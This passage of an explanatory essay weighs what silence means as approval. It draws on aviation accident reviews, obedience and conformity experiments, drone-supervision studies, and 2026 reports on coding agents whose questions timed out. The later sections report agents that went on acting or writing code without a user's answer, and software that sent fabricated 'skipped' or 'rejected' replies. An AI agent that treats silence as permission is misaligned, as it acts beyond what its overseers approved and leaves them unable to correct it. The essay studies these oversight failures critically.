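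A second mistake is to assume that a pattern among countries also holds among the people in them. Statisticians call this the ecological fallacy. In the survey, samples with a higher share of managers reported more silence from self-interest, with a correlation of 0.38. But among people in the same sample, the correlation between being a manager and this kind of silence was −0.01, so managers were no more likely than anyone else to stay silent for that reason. Some other difference between the samples must explain the first correlation.

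Hofstede insisted that his index described societies and should not be used to judge individuals. Software that used the national score for an engineer's nationality to interpret their silence would make the inference he warned against.

### Failures to challenge in airline accidents

Surveys depend on what people remember and will admit. Accident files avoid that problem because cockpit voice recorders capture what a crew said at the time. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, covers 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which investigators had cited the crew's actions.

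The study identified 302 errors in the 37 accidents. Of these, 70 were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's mistake, and they occurred in 31 of the accidents. In 53 of the 70 cases, the uncorrected mistake was one that investigators had named as a cause of the accident. In one accident, the captain did not work out how long the remaining fuel would last, and the first officer, the second in command, did not voice concern in time.

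Crews let tactical errors pass far more often than procedural ones. The NTSB recorded a failure to challenge for 28 of 51 errors of tactical decision, such as continuing an unsafe approach to the runway, and for 11 of 73 errors of procedure, such as skipping a checklist. The comparison is rough because some of the remaining errors were challenged and others left too little evidence to tell. A plausible explanation for the difference is that a first officer who points out a missed checklist item is enforcing an undisputed rule, while one who questions a decision may seem to question the captain's authority.

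Timing makes it harder to speak up. Of the 28 unchallenged decisions, 20 were failures to act. A captain who has not yet abandoned a bad approach might still do so in the next few seconds, so the first officer can put off the challenge and hope the captain corrects the error. An engineer who sees "looks good" at noon has a similar reason to wait, because the manager could still think of the billing job before five.

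First officers made 54 of the 70 failures. That is about the share the division of work would produce, since the captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents and the first officer's job was to monitor, so it does not by itself show that low rank silences people. It could also have mattered that more than half of the first officers with available data were in their first year in that position at the airline, and that 11 of the 15 crews with known histories were on their first day together.

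The greatest limitation is that investigators could not tell from the tape whether the monitoring pilot had missed the error or had noticed it and kept quiet. Dismukes, a NASA psychologist, and his coauthors found evidence of missed errors in confidential reports that pilots had filed about 107 incidents. In 35 of them, the monitoring pilot reported being too busy with other duties to catch the other pilot's error in time. In 13 of the 35, the pilot was looking down, usually doing paperwork or programming the flight computer. Pilots may find it easier to admit to being busy than to being intimidated, so these reports can't show how common each explanation is. Simulator experiments can better distinguish the two, because researchers plant the error themselves and can ask the pilot afterwards whether they noticed it.

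Accident files also leave out silences that did no harm. First officers let captains' errors pass in 31 of 37 accidents, which would be strong evidence that silence is dangerous if they almost never did so on ordinary flights, but unremarkable if they let most errors pass there too. The NTSB had no comparable count for safe flights and warned that the accidents did not necessarily represent flights in general.

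The choice of cases also matters, because the study included only accidents in which investigators had already faulted the crew. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, examined 169 accidents involving the ten major US airlines between 1983 and 1995. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30% of them. In at least a third of those, about 15 accidents, the pilots had not properly used crew resource management, training in how to share work, question one another and decide as a team. Poor teamwork, of which silence is only one form, therefore contributed to roughly one in eleven of the accidents.

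### Tenerife and Guam

On March 27, 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway at Tenerife, killing 583 people. The KLM captain, one of the airline's senior instructors, had begun his takeoff without clearance while a Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway. Two of his crew had spoken up. When he first moved the throttles forward, the first officer told him they did not yet have clearance, and the captain stopped and told him to ask for it. The controller then gave them a route to fly after takeoff but not permission to take off, and the captain started to roll anyway. This time the first officer did not stop him. Seconds later, the flight engineer heard a radio message from the Pan Am aircraft and asked whether it was clear of the runway. The captain emphatically said yes, and nobody objected again.

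The Spanish investigators suggested that the captain's prestige may have made it hard for the other two crew members to imagine him making such a mistake. The Dutch authorities placed more weight on ambiguous radio messages and on interference that partly blocked a warning from the tower. Both accounts fit the recording. If the Spanish investigators were right about prestige, the crew may have been less afraid of the captain than convinced that he knew something they did not, in which case a private channel for objections would not have helped.

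Power distance is a poor explanation for what happened at Tenerife, because the Netherlands scores 38, slightly below the United States. The accident shows that a crew from a country with a low score can still fail to press an objection. An objection can also fail when it is phrased as a question. The engineer's question gave the captain a chance to reconsider, but it also let him dismiss the concern with one word.

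National culture became central to the debate over a later crash. On August 6, 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill while approaching Guam at night in rain, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. The glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway, was out of service. The captain descended too early without the airport in sight. About six seconds before impact, the first officer called to abandon the landing.

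The NTSB concluded in its 2000 report that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly, together with the first officer and flight engineer's failure to monitor and cross-check him. It listed as contributing factors the captain's fatigue, the airline's inadequate training, and the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to restrict a ground-based system that could have warned controllers that the aircraft was too low. The statement of cause did not mention Korean culture.

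Malcolm Gladwell made the cultural argument in *Outliers* (2008). On the recording, the first officer comments on the rain and the flight engineer praises the weather radar. Gladwell took both remarks as veiled warnings not to count on seeing the runway, from subordinates who could not openly contradict their captain. He also cited research on pilots in which South Korea had the second-highest power distance of the countries compared, after Brazil. In his account, Korean Air became much safer after it brought in an outside manager who required better English and retrained the crews.

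In 2013, the Korean-American blog *Ask a Korean!* argued that Gladwell had quoted the transcript selectively and read too much into ordinary remarks about the weather. Age counts for a lot in Korean etiquette, and the flight engineer was 57 while the captain was 42, so a simple story about deference to seniors doesn't fit. The first officer also eventually said plainly that the crew should abandon the landing. Gladwell defended his reading in a reply on the blog, noting that people in the industry had also seen a cultural problem at the airline.

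The critics have the better case on this crash, although they haven't shown that culture played no part. The remarks about the weather could be hints, but nobody can establish that from the words alone, and the crew may not have realized how low they were. Fatigue, poor training and the missing warning are enough to explain the accident without Korean culture. Hofstede's general score for South Korea is lower than the one for France. The pilot data are more relevant, but attitudes in a group may not explain how the three members of the Guam crew behaved that night.

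Korean Air's later record is also ambiguous evidence. The airline went more than two decades after 1999 without another fatal crash, with mostly Korean pilots. Gladwell can answer that the new training worked because it changed how crews dealt with hierarchy. But the airline changed many other things at the same time. And if training can change how readily a first officer speaks up, a fixed national score is a poor predictor of what that officer will do.

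## Experiments on objecting to superiors and vetoing machines

Experiments can help show whether people missed a mistake or noticed it but did not object, which accident recordings rarely show. Experimenters can also change one condition, such as how a superior behaves or whether a machine waits for approval, and count how many more people object.

### Nurses and a dangerous order

In a study published in 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a man telephone 22 nurses on their wards. He called himself Dr. Smith, a name the nurses didn't know, and told each of them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. He promised to sign the order later. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, the drug was not on the hospital's approved list, and nurses were not supposed to take such orders by phone. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the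 capsules, which were harmless, and an observer stopped each one before she could.

According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, about half of the 21 nurses had not noticed the overdose, and the others assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. An anonymous way to object would not have helped the first group, and it would probably have done little for the second, because nurses who trusted the dose had no objection to raise.

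Hofling's team also described the situation to 12 graduate nurses and 21 student nurses who weren't in the experiment and asked what they would do. Ten of the graduates and all of the students said they would refuse. A team's own prediction of how it would react to a bad plan can evidently be far too optimistic, so an agent shouldn't use one to estimate how often people will speak up.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got nearly the opposite result in 1977. In their experiment, a doctor ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and the nurses could talk to colleagues as usual. Only 2 of 18 were ready to obey. According to Simply Psychology, Rank and Jacobson thought that nurses who knew what an overdose could do found it easier to justify defying the doctor. That fits a common belief in workplace surveys that employees need solid grounds before raising a problem.

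Silence would be much stronger evidence that an order was safe if nurses behaved as they did in Rank and Jacobson's 1977 study than if they behaved as they did in Hofling's. Suppose 10% of orders are dangerous, a refusal counts as an objection, and nobody refuses a safe order. The absence of an objection would then lower the chance of a dangerous order from 10% to 1.2% with the 1977 refusal rate, but only to 9.6% with Hofling's. Nobody can say how much each difference between the studies contributed, because Rank and Jacobson changed both the drug and the opportunity to talk, and a decade had passed.

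Like the 1977 nurses, the engineer in the migration case knows exactly what would go wrong. But the engineer can comply even more easily, by doing nothing, whereas a nurse had to fetch the drug and carry it to the patient.

### Trainees and first officers who see a superior's mistake

In a randomized trial published in 2014, Barzallo Salazar and colleagues tested how a superior's manner affects whether subordinates speak up. They had 55 medical students assist a surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged some students to speak up and discouraged others, then deliberately made a mistake. Among the 28 encouraged students, 23 (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 of the 27 discouraged students (30%).

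Some of the silent students may have missed the mistake. But students were randomly assigned to the groups, so about as many in each should have been able to spot it, and most of the difference probably comes from willingness to speak up. If the prior chance of a mistake were 10%, silence from an encouraged student would lower it to 1.9%, but silence from a discouraged one would lower it only to 7.3%. An agent that stored one fixed speak-up rate for each engineer would miss a change this large. The manager's "looks good" is less discouraging than a surgeon telling a student to keep quiet, but an agent should still expect people in the channel to be less likely to point out a mistake after it.

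People who do speak up may not say "stop". In the 1990s, Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu asked American airline pilots what they would say to the other pilot in several risky situations. Captains mostly chose commands, while first officers mostly chose hints, such as a remark about how bad the weather ahead looked. The situations were imagined, and Hofling's 33 volunteers show that such answers can predict behavior badly. If anything, first officers may be less direct in flight than they were in their answers.

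In an earlier simulator study by Harper, Kidera and Cullen (1971), captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated on the approach to landing. In about a quarter of the flights, the first officer did not take control and the simulated aircraft hit the ground. The first officer's own life would have been at stake in a real flight, so a strong personal interest in a good outcome doesn't guarantee that someone will step in, although the off-switch game assumes it does.

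### Agreeing with a wrong majority

Silence can also come from a wish to fit in with equals. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. People working alone almost never got it wrong. But each group had only one real participant, and on some rounds all the others, who were working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the majority on about 37% of those rounds, although roughly a quarter of participants never did.

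When participants could write their answers privately after hearing the others, conformity fell by about two-thirds. Many who had conformed aloud must have known, or at least suspected, the right answer. For the same reason, a sixth "looks good" in a chat channel where five people have typed it is weak evidence that the sender agrees.

Rod Bond and Peter Smith combined 133 experiments of this kind from 17 countries in a 1996 meta-analysis. People conformed more in collectivist countries, where they tend to define themselves through their groups, than in individualist ones. This held for three surveys that Bond and Smith used to rank countries. Conformity was also higher when the majority was larger and lower when the majority consisted of outsiders. In the American studies, conformity had declined since the 1950s.

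These results support the idea that the same public silence can mean different things in different countries. They measure behavior, so they aren't affected by differences in how people in each country use survey scales. But most of the experiments took place in the United States, and many of the other 16 countries have few studies. A pattern among countries also may not hold among the people in them. The American decline shows that a country's level can change within a few decades, which is another reason not to build a national figure into software.

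Asch's groups also had no boss. Collectivism and power distance tend to go together across countries, but they are distinct. A person who readily contradicts colleagues may still defer to a manager. The experiment is therefore a better model of the ten engineers who see one another's replies than of the junior engineer who sees the manager's reply.

### Approving or vetoing a drone's actions

A person who supervises several machines may have nobody to offend by objecting. In that case, silence mostly means that the person was busy, did not notice a problem or trusted the machine. Researchers have used simulated drones to test whether people catch more of a machine's mistakes under management by consent, where the machine waits for approval, or management by exception, where it acts unless they veto the action.

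Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had operators control up to four simulated vehicles in a target-finding task, and varied the level of automation and the accuracy of the computer's advice. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a review of the field by Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), reports that consent had clear advantages over both manual control and exception. The advantage over exception disappeared in a follow-up study that Ruff ran with other colleagues in 2004.

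*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that seemed to favor management by exception, in which the machine acts unless a person vetoes it. Twelve people, mostly students and military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy 19 targets. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each participant completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. Three people used each of four kinds of computer support.

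| Condition | What the computer did | Who armed and fired the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule as text | The operator |
| Passive | Drew the schedule as a colored timeline | The operator |
| Active | Added warnings of busy periods and suggested schedule changes | The operator |
| Super active | Drew the timeline and carried out attacks | The computer, unless the operator vetoed |

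The super active condition is management by exception. Up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing, a box appeared beside the drone's timeline, which the operator could use to stop the action. When many unexpected events occurred, this group scored significantly higher than the active group, but not significantly higher than the other two. Its drones also spent less time waiting for attention.

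Observers rated the super active group best at understanding what was currently happening, but that rating was partly circular. It depended on how many times drones flew on through enemy fire without the operator stepping in, and on how long they waited at targets because the operator had lost track of them. A drone that fires by itself has little need to wait at a target, whether or not the operator is paying attention.

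The most serious errors happened when an operator let a drone destroy a target that headquarters had taken off the list. A red message and a sound announced each cancellation. The report's summary states that the exception condition led to more of these "catastrophic events", in which a drone destroyed a friendly target, but the detailed results are much weaker. There were only eight such errors, seven of them in the busier sessions, and the difference between the four conditions was far from significant (p = 0.878). The manual group, who had to fire every weapon themselves, was also among the worst.

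In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a later article on the same experiment, Cummings and Mitchell suggest that the exception group suffered from automation bias, meaning that they did not look for evidence against what the computer was about to do. That is plausible, but it can't explain the errors of the manual group, who had no automated attack to trust. Someone who misses the cancellation will make the error in either group, by failing to veto the computer's shot or by firing it by hand. The results suggest that workload mattered more than whether people had to act or veto. In the busier sessions, with nominally three chances per person, people made this error seven times in 36 chances, or about 19%. In the quieter sessions, they made it once in 24 chances, or about 4%.

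The experiment is often relevant to arguments about consent, but it had no true consent condition. Cummings and Mitchell treat the active condition as the nearest equivalent. That condition is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale rather than level 5, because the computer only suggested changes to the schedule and the operator did the rest.

The active group's poor performance had little to do with approval. The display highlighted busy periods well into the future, and operators responded by repeatedly asking headquarters to move their deadlines. Headquarters nearly always granted requests made 15 minutes ahead and never granted those made at the last moment, but operators kept asking and neglected the drones that needed immediate attention. A different display might have reversed the ranking.

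*Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies* (Liu, Reynolds and colleagues, 2013) compared consent and exception directly. Pilots, air traffic controllers and people with neither background flew a simulated unmanned aircraft. The researchers found no significant difference in performance, workload or situational awareness between the two arrangements or among the three groups. This counts against a large advantage for either arrangement in that task, though it doesn't prove that they are equally good.

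### Why the drone studies disagree

Consent and exception differ most when the operator doesn't check an action. Suppose a computer proposes 100 actions, 10 of them wrong, and a busy operator has time to check only 80% of each kind but catches every wrong action they check. Under exception, 2 wrong actions go ahead unchecked. Under consent, no wrong action goes ahead, but 18 sound ones stall because the operator never approves them. Consent is better if a wrong action does more than nine times as much damage as a stalled sound one.

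Whether consent or exception works better depends on how the researchers score performance. At MIT, operators scored higher for destroying targets, and each target had a deadline, so a computer that fired on time without waiting for approval had an advantage. Cummings and Mitchell advise against exception where a mistaken action would have severe consequences, as with the release of a weapon, and consider it more suitable for reconnaissance. A stalled database migration usually means an evening's delay, but a bad one may lose payments, which favors consent unless the agent can easily reverse the migration.

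The balance also depends on how accurate the automation is. If 20 of the 100 actions are wrong rather than 10, consent is the better arrangement once a wrong action does more than four times the damage of a stalled one. McCarley and Wickens, in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, cite experiments in which imperfect automation still helped operators if it was right more than about 80% of the time. They stress that this figure is far from fixed, because the type and priority of the task also matter. A veto arrangement that works well with an accurate agent could work badly if the agent becomes less accurate, even when the people watching it behave as before.

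This comparison assumes that people who give consent have checked what they are approving. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested that assumption with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either an instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was about to carry one out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to detect these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the automation, although it needed their consent.

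The pilots did particularly badly when the automation was going to carry out an instruction inappropriately, and worst of all when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. The manager who approves the migration is in a similar position, because the agent will do more than the manager would expect from its message.

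Small samples can also account for some of the disagreement. With three people in each condition at MIT, one unusually careful or careless participant could change a group's ranking.

Porat and colleagues describe a drone simulation by Calhoun and others that complicates Miller's idea of giving each part of a job its own degree of authority. Operators first assigned sensor tasks to vehicles and then dealt with their routes. They performed better when both steps had the same level of automation, apparently because they were less likely to lose track of what the computer was doing by itself. An agent that waits for approval at some steps but not at others should therefore state at each step whether it will wait. Otherwise the engineer may think the switch to the new server still needs approval and see no hurry to object.

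### Politeness towards robots and chatbots

Drone operators had no social reason to be polite to the computer, but an agent that writes in full sentences might give people one. Experiments in the 1990s suggested that even a simple computer could prompt politeness. People who had just worked with a computer rated it more favorably when they gave the rating on that same computer than when they gave it on a different computer or on paper. Researchers took this as a sign that people apply social rules to machines automatically.

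Lumer, Lachenmaier and colleagues (2023), in *Indirect politeness of disconfirming answers to humans and robots*, tested a situation closer to objecting. A robot or a human asked 40 participants questions designed to draw a "no" or to put them in an awkward position. Participants softened their disagreement with indirect language more often when talking to a human than to a robot. The researchers took this as evidence against the theory that people carry social habits over to machines without thinking.

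Lachenmaier and colleagues later cited the experiment as evidence that people save face even with robots. Both statements can be true, since people may be somewhat polite to a robot and more polite to a person. For an AI agent, the difference is the more useful finding because it makes politeness towards the software a less likely explanation for the engineer's silence than politeness towards the manager.

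Coelho and colleagues (2026) found a more mixed pattern in *Do We Mitigate Face Threatening Acts Even When Communicating with Faceless Robotic Arms*. Native German speakers assembled an IKEA shelf with either a human partner or a robotic arm that supposedly understood speech. With the arm, they used more direct commands but also more stock polite forms, such as "could you". With the human, they asked for information more often and softened their wording in subtler ways. The study bears only indirectly on objections, because participants were instructing a helper rather than contradicting one.

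Politeness towards AI also fades over time. In *Mind your manners*, Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025) gave 1,684 participants a series of text-based tasks with a conversational AI system. Participants became less polite as they went on, apart from a brief recovery at the start of the second task, and the decline was faster than in an existing set of conversations between humans. The AI was randomly shown with no icon, a robot icon or a human face, and people stayed polite for longer when the picture was human-like.

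The comparison between the icons is the stronger result, because the human conversations came from a separate dataset and may have differed in other ways. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, also point out that the experiment ran between May and July 2024 with a single unnamed model, so people may treat current systems differently. Lazebnik and colleagues measured polite wording and did not test whether anyone withheld a correction. If politeness and withholding corrections are linked, giving a database agent a friendly human face could make people slightly slower to correct it.

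Records of ordinary use suggest that people are rarely deferential to a chatbot. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from the spring of 2026, using a language model to classify them so that no researcher had to read them. The user's tone was blunt in 81.5% of conversations, polite in 5.6% and deferential in 0.4%. About half of the conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or an error, and in 78.7% of those the user tried to fix it.

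The figures make it hard to argue that people keep quiet because a chatbot intimidates them. But people may be blunt only to save typing, and someone who types short commands could still accept a bad answer without comment. The sample covers conversations on Claude's website and leaves out agents such as Claude Code, which carry out longer tasks. It also includes only conversations that no user's boss was reading.

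That is the main difference from the migration channel, where the plan comes from software but the manager has endorsed it and the engineer's colleagues will see any reply. Few people would hesitate to tell the agent in a private window that it had forgotten the billing job. None of these experiments combined a machine's proposal with a superior's public approval, so they can't show how much of the ease people feel with a machine remains when a human has endorsed its proposal.

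### Estimating a real team's speak-up rate

Comparisons within an experiment are a better guide to a real team than the rates themselves. If a surgeon's discouragement cuts students' objections by more than half, a manager's discouragement probably has some effect on engineers. But an agent has no reason to expect a rate of 30% or 82% in its own channel.

Laboratory rates of objection could be too high. Volunteers in a simulator don't risk a promotion by objecting, and they will probably never see the surgeon again. They also encounter errors far more often than most overseers. All eight descents in Olson and Sarter's study contained a conflict, whereas an engineer might read fifty sound migration plans before a flawed one arrives, and by then might only skim them. On the other hand, the drone operators at MIT had only two and a half to three hours of experience with their system, counting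 training and both test sessions. An engineer who has looked after a database for years should recognize more flaws than they did.

A company could measure its own rate by copying Hofling's method. It would post plans with known flaws in a setting where they can do no damage, count the objections, and then ask the people who stayed silent whether they had noticed anything. The count gives an estimate of rv, the chance that a person both recognizes a flaw and reports it, and the interviews help separate failures to recognize a flaw from failures to report it. Some of the plans would need a manager's "looks good", because a test without it would overestimate rv in the cases that matter most.

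Such a test needs many plans to be precise. If an engineer objected to 6 of 20 flawed plans, the best estimate of rv would be 30%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 52%. If a plan had a 10% prior chance of a flaw, the chance remaining after that engineer stayed silent could then be between about 5% and 9%.

Secret tests can also harm the people being tested. The nurses in Hofling's study could not give informed consent, and some were very distressed, according to Get Revising's study notes, *Hofling et al. (1966)*. Engineers who discover that their employer has secretly tested them may trust the channel less and object less often. Telling them beforehand that some plans are tests would avoid the deception, but people who expect a test read more carefully than usual.

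## What deployed assistants do when nobody answers

When an AI agent asks a question and gets no reply, it can wait, give up or carry on. The company that built the agent usually decides which in advance. Documentation, release notes and bug reports from 2026 show what several companies chose. One of them, Anthropic, changed its choice in July without announcing it.

### Claude Code's 60-second timer

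Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user a multiple-choice question partway through a task, such as whether to work on the test server or the live one. It used to wait until the user replied, but version 2.1.198, released on July 1, 2026, waited only 60 seconds.

nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the developer Olaf Alders, describes what happened when the time ran out. The software sent the model a note that the user might be away, with the instruction to "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far". Users saw a countdown only in the last 20 seconds. If someone had answered part of a longer set of questions and stepped away, the software submitted those answers and left the model to guess the rest.

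The timer didn't affect requests to approve a plan or permission prompts, in which Claude Code asks before it runs a command or edits a file. But some teams had turned off permission prompts or pre-approved commands such as deployment. For those teams, a question was the last point at which the agent would stop.

Anthropic listed thirty changes for the version but did not mention the timer. On July 2 a user named Aleksey Nogin reported the timer on GitHub, where developers track bugs, and within an hour someone else had found an undocumented setting that controlled it. The report received 384 thumbs-ups and 143 comments. About two days after Nogin's report, Anthropic released version 2.1.200, in which questions "no longer auto-continue by default", according to the release notes.

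The timer still exists for people who want it. Tsukuboshi's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (2026) says users can choose a length of time, such as 60 seconds, 5 minutes or 10 minutes, or "never", which is now the default. The timer can be set only in a user's personal settings, so a project's shared files can't impose one on everyone who works on it. When time runs out, the software now submits whichever option the user has selected, or none, and ignores the model's recommendation, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026).

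In July, Anthropic wrote both the question and the rule about what silence would mean, much as Paul Felthouse did in his letter about the horse. Now the user writes the rule, which gives the agent stronger authority to continue, but the agent is no better able to predict which answer the user would have picked.

### The engineer's reasons and the users' complaints

In a Hacker News discussion of Alders's analysis, Thariq, the engineer who maintains the question tool, took responsibility for the change. People had complained that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs. Feedback inside Anthropic had been good, but Thariq agreed that the timer should have been optional and included in the list of changes. Thariq also wrote, "I did not really intend AskUserQuestion to be a safety gate", but recognized that some users treated it as one.

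Several users confirmed that they had left the agent with hours of work and come back to find that it had stopped early on to ask something. One defended the timer as the right default, arguing that models are good enough to pick an option and that the user can correct them afterwards. Another thought it unwise to rely on the agent to ask, and argued that limits on what it can do should come from outside the agent.

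The complaints were mostly about people who were at their desks. One user looked up the answer on a second screen and turned back to find the question gone. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), a blog post, reports that the agent answered its own questions three times in one day while the blogger was still considering the options. The post is from July 9, after Anthropic had changed the default, so the blogger was probably running an older version. Others worried that a wrong guess could overwrite unsaved work, since Claude Code doesn't automatically save a version of the files before it asks, and that a change to a remote server might be impossible to undo.

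Both sides can be right, because the value of continuing depends on where the user is. Suppose the user is away for three hours, the agent could finish the job in that time, and a wrong guess takes one hour to undo. Continuing then saves time on average if the agent guesses right more than 25% of the time. If the user is at the desk and would have answered two minutes later, continuing saves only two minutes, so the agent has to be right about 97% of the time to break even. If a wrong guess would destroy 30 hours of unsaved work, the agent has to be right about 91% of the time even when the user is away for three hours. After 60 seconds of silence, the agent can't tell whether the user has gone out or is at the desk reading.

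One commenter made what seems the most useful point in the discussion, that the tool handles requests for authorization, missing information and preferences, and that these shouldn't share one timeout policy. If an agent asks which of two equivalent libraries to use, it can guess and move on. If the database agent asks whether anything writes to the old server after 5 p.m., it won't learn about the billing job by using its best judgment. And if it asks whether it may switch customers to the new server, guessing the manager's answer doesn't give it permission.

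One merit of the note to the model was that it accurately described the silence as a possible absence rather than as agreement. A model given this information can treat its choice as a guess, pick the option that is easiest to reverse, and tell the user about the guess later.

### Defaults in other products

In other products, the default when nobody answers ranges from performing the action to cancelling it. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* is a guide to configuring agents that work with data from factories and other industrial sites. A new agent acts without asking anyone until the customer changes its settings. The customer can make some actions "supervised", such as adjusting the threshold for an alert, and others "controlled", such as deleting records, and the agent asks before taking either kind. By default, it waits five minutes for a reply and then performs the action "as if a person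 approved it".

That fallback is hard to reconcile with HiveMQ's account of controlled actions, which are supposed to run only after explicit approval. HiveMQ advises customers to set the timeout for these actions to "reject", but lists "continue" as the default. Customers who rely on the "controlled" label would do well to test it by leaving a harmless request unanswered.

The guide also covers agents that run overnight, when requests may expire before anyone sees them. HiveMQ suggests that customers notify somebody on call, run the agent only during staffed hours, or, for actions that can tolerate running without approval, use a short timeout and let the agent continue. With the short timeout, nobody is there to object, so rv is zero and the request does not make the action safer.

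Cancelling an action when nobody answers can be risky. In one of HiveMQ's examples, an agent finds that products are failing quality checks and asks to stop the production line. If nobody answers within ten minutes, it drops the request and the line keeps running. Whoever sets the default has to decide whether a needless stop would be worse than another shift of faulty products.

In another example, the agent writes, "I adjusted the threshold," and asks whether this was appropriate, although under the settings shown it makes the adjustment only after a reply or a timeout. An operator may think the change has already happened and see no hurry to answer. Their silence would then let through a change that an objection could have prevented.

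Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* takes the opposite approach to HiveMQ's fallback. It is a sample program from Temporal, whose software keeps long-running jobs going through crashes. A language model proposes an action, and if the action is risky, the program waits for a person's decision. The example request is to delete all test data from a production database. If nobody decides within five minutes, the program ends with a timeout result and deletes nothing. According to Temporal, such a program can wait for days, or indefinitely, without using any computing power, so the main drawback of waiting is the delay to the user's work.

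A sample program for Microsoft's Agent Framework, from September 2026, is stricter still. An agent asks to buy ten shares in a simulated trade, and the user has five seconds to type yes or no. If the user doesn't answer, the program repeats the question up to five times and then denies the trade. After one denial, it also refuses any later request the agent makes under the same instruction, so the agent can't wear the user down by asking again. These are teaching examples with deliberately short timers, and developers who copy them can change the numbers.

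Some toolkits let the developer decide what happens when a user never answers. In Anthropic's toolkit for building applications on Claude, questions and permission requests both pause the agent until the application responds, so the developer has to decide what the application should send back if the user doesn't reply.

### When software reports an answer nobody gave

In 2026, the AI agent built into the code editor Cursor sometimes received replies that the user had never sent.

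A user documented this in a bug report from the spring, *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*. The user had the agent ask eight sets of test questions and never submitted an answer. Each time, after a delay of between 18 minutes and more than three hours, the agent received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". Pressing the skip button sends the agent exactly the same text. Once, the message arrived while the user was still filling in the answers.

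Cursor's staff confirmed the bug. When an idle connection dropped, the software closed the pending question with an empty result, then converted that into the message about skipping. So the time users had to answer depended on network equipment, and nobody had chosen it.

When a user presses the skip button, the agent can infer that they have seen the questions and are content to let it decide. A dropped connection is equally likely whatever the user thinks, so by Bayes' rule it should not change the agent's beliefs. The agent received the same message in both cases, so it could not tell them apart. The user asked for a separate message for timeouts, but Cursor decided instead to stop the software from skipping questions by itself.

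In February, Cursor staff described a related fault as a known issue in *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*. Users of Cursor's plan mode expect the agent to agree a plan with them before it changes any files, but it went ahead when its questions timed out. In June, staff told another user that recent versions no longer skipped questions. The user tested three situations on version 3.7.40, including one with a half-typed answer, and reported in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that in all three the agent still wrongly treated its question as skipped. Staff say the agent keeps waiting from version 3.10 onwards.

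In a later version, requests to change mode still timed out. In *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a user of version 3.14.7 explicitly asked the agent to work in plan mode, then switched to another task. The agent asked for approval to enter plan mode, and when the user came back, it reported that the user had rejected the switch. Cursor staff explained that these requests expire after 15 seconds. If Cursor is in the background, the agent receives a rejection even though nobody clicked "reject".

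Treating silence as a refusal usually makes an agent more cautious, but here it cancelled the step the user had requested as a precaution. HiveMQ's advice for regulated records has a milder version of the same flaw. For actions that need a recorded human decision, the company recommends rejection on timeout because this "records a refusal". An auditor could later believe that a person had considered the action and turned it down. Temporal's separate timeout result avoids this confusion without adding any drawbacks.

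The table compares what happens when nobody has changed the settings.

| Product or sample | How long it waits | What happens without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.198, questions | 60 seconds | The model uses its own judgment |
| Claude Code 2.1.200 and later, questions | No limit | The agent keeps waiting |
| HiveMQ, requests for approval | 5 minutes | The agent performs the action |
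| Temporal, sample program | 5 minutes | The program ends without acting |
| Sample for Microsoft's Agent Framework | Five attempts of 5 seconds | The program denies the action |
| Cursor 3.10 and later, questions | No limit | The agent keeps waiting |
| Cursor 3.14.7, requests to change mode | 15 seconds | The agent stays in its current mode |

### Does Codex have a fixed timeout?

In the Hacker News discussion, one user wrote that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a 60-second timeout and that OpenAI refuses to let people turn it off. The April 2026 version of OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documentation does not confirm this. Its passage on questions to the user mentions no timer and explains only that the software clears an unanswered question when a turn starts, ends or is interrupted.

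Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions*, a guide from the software company Aident, more specifically attributes the 60-second limit to an optional field that the model can attach to a question. Questions without the field have no time limit. If Mercer is right, the timeout is real but not fixed. It is still odd that the model asking the question also sets how long the person has to answer. Users had asked for a setting to disable the timer, and their request was still open on July 31. Mercer suggests instructing the model never to attach the field, and using a small script to remove it if the model attaches it anyway.

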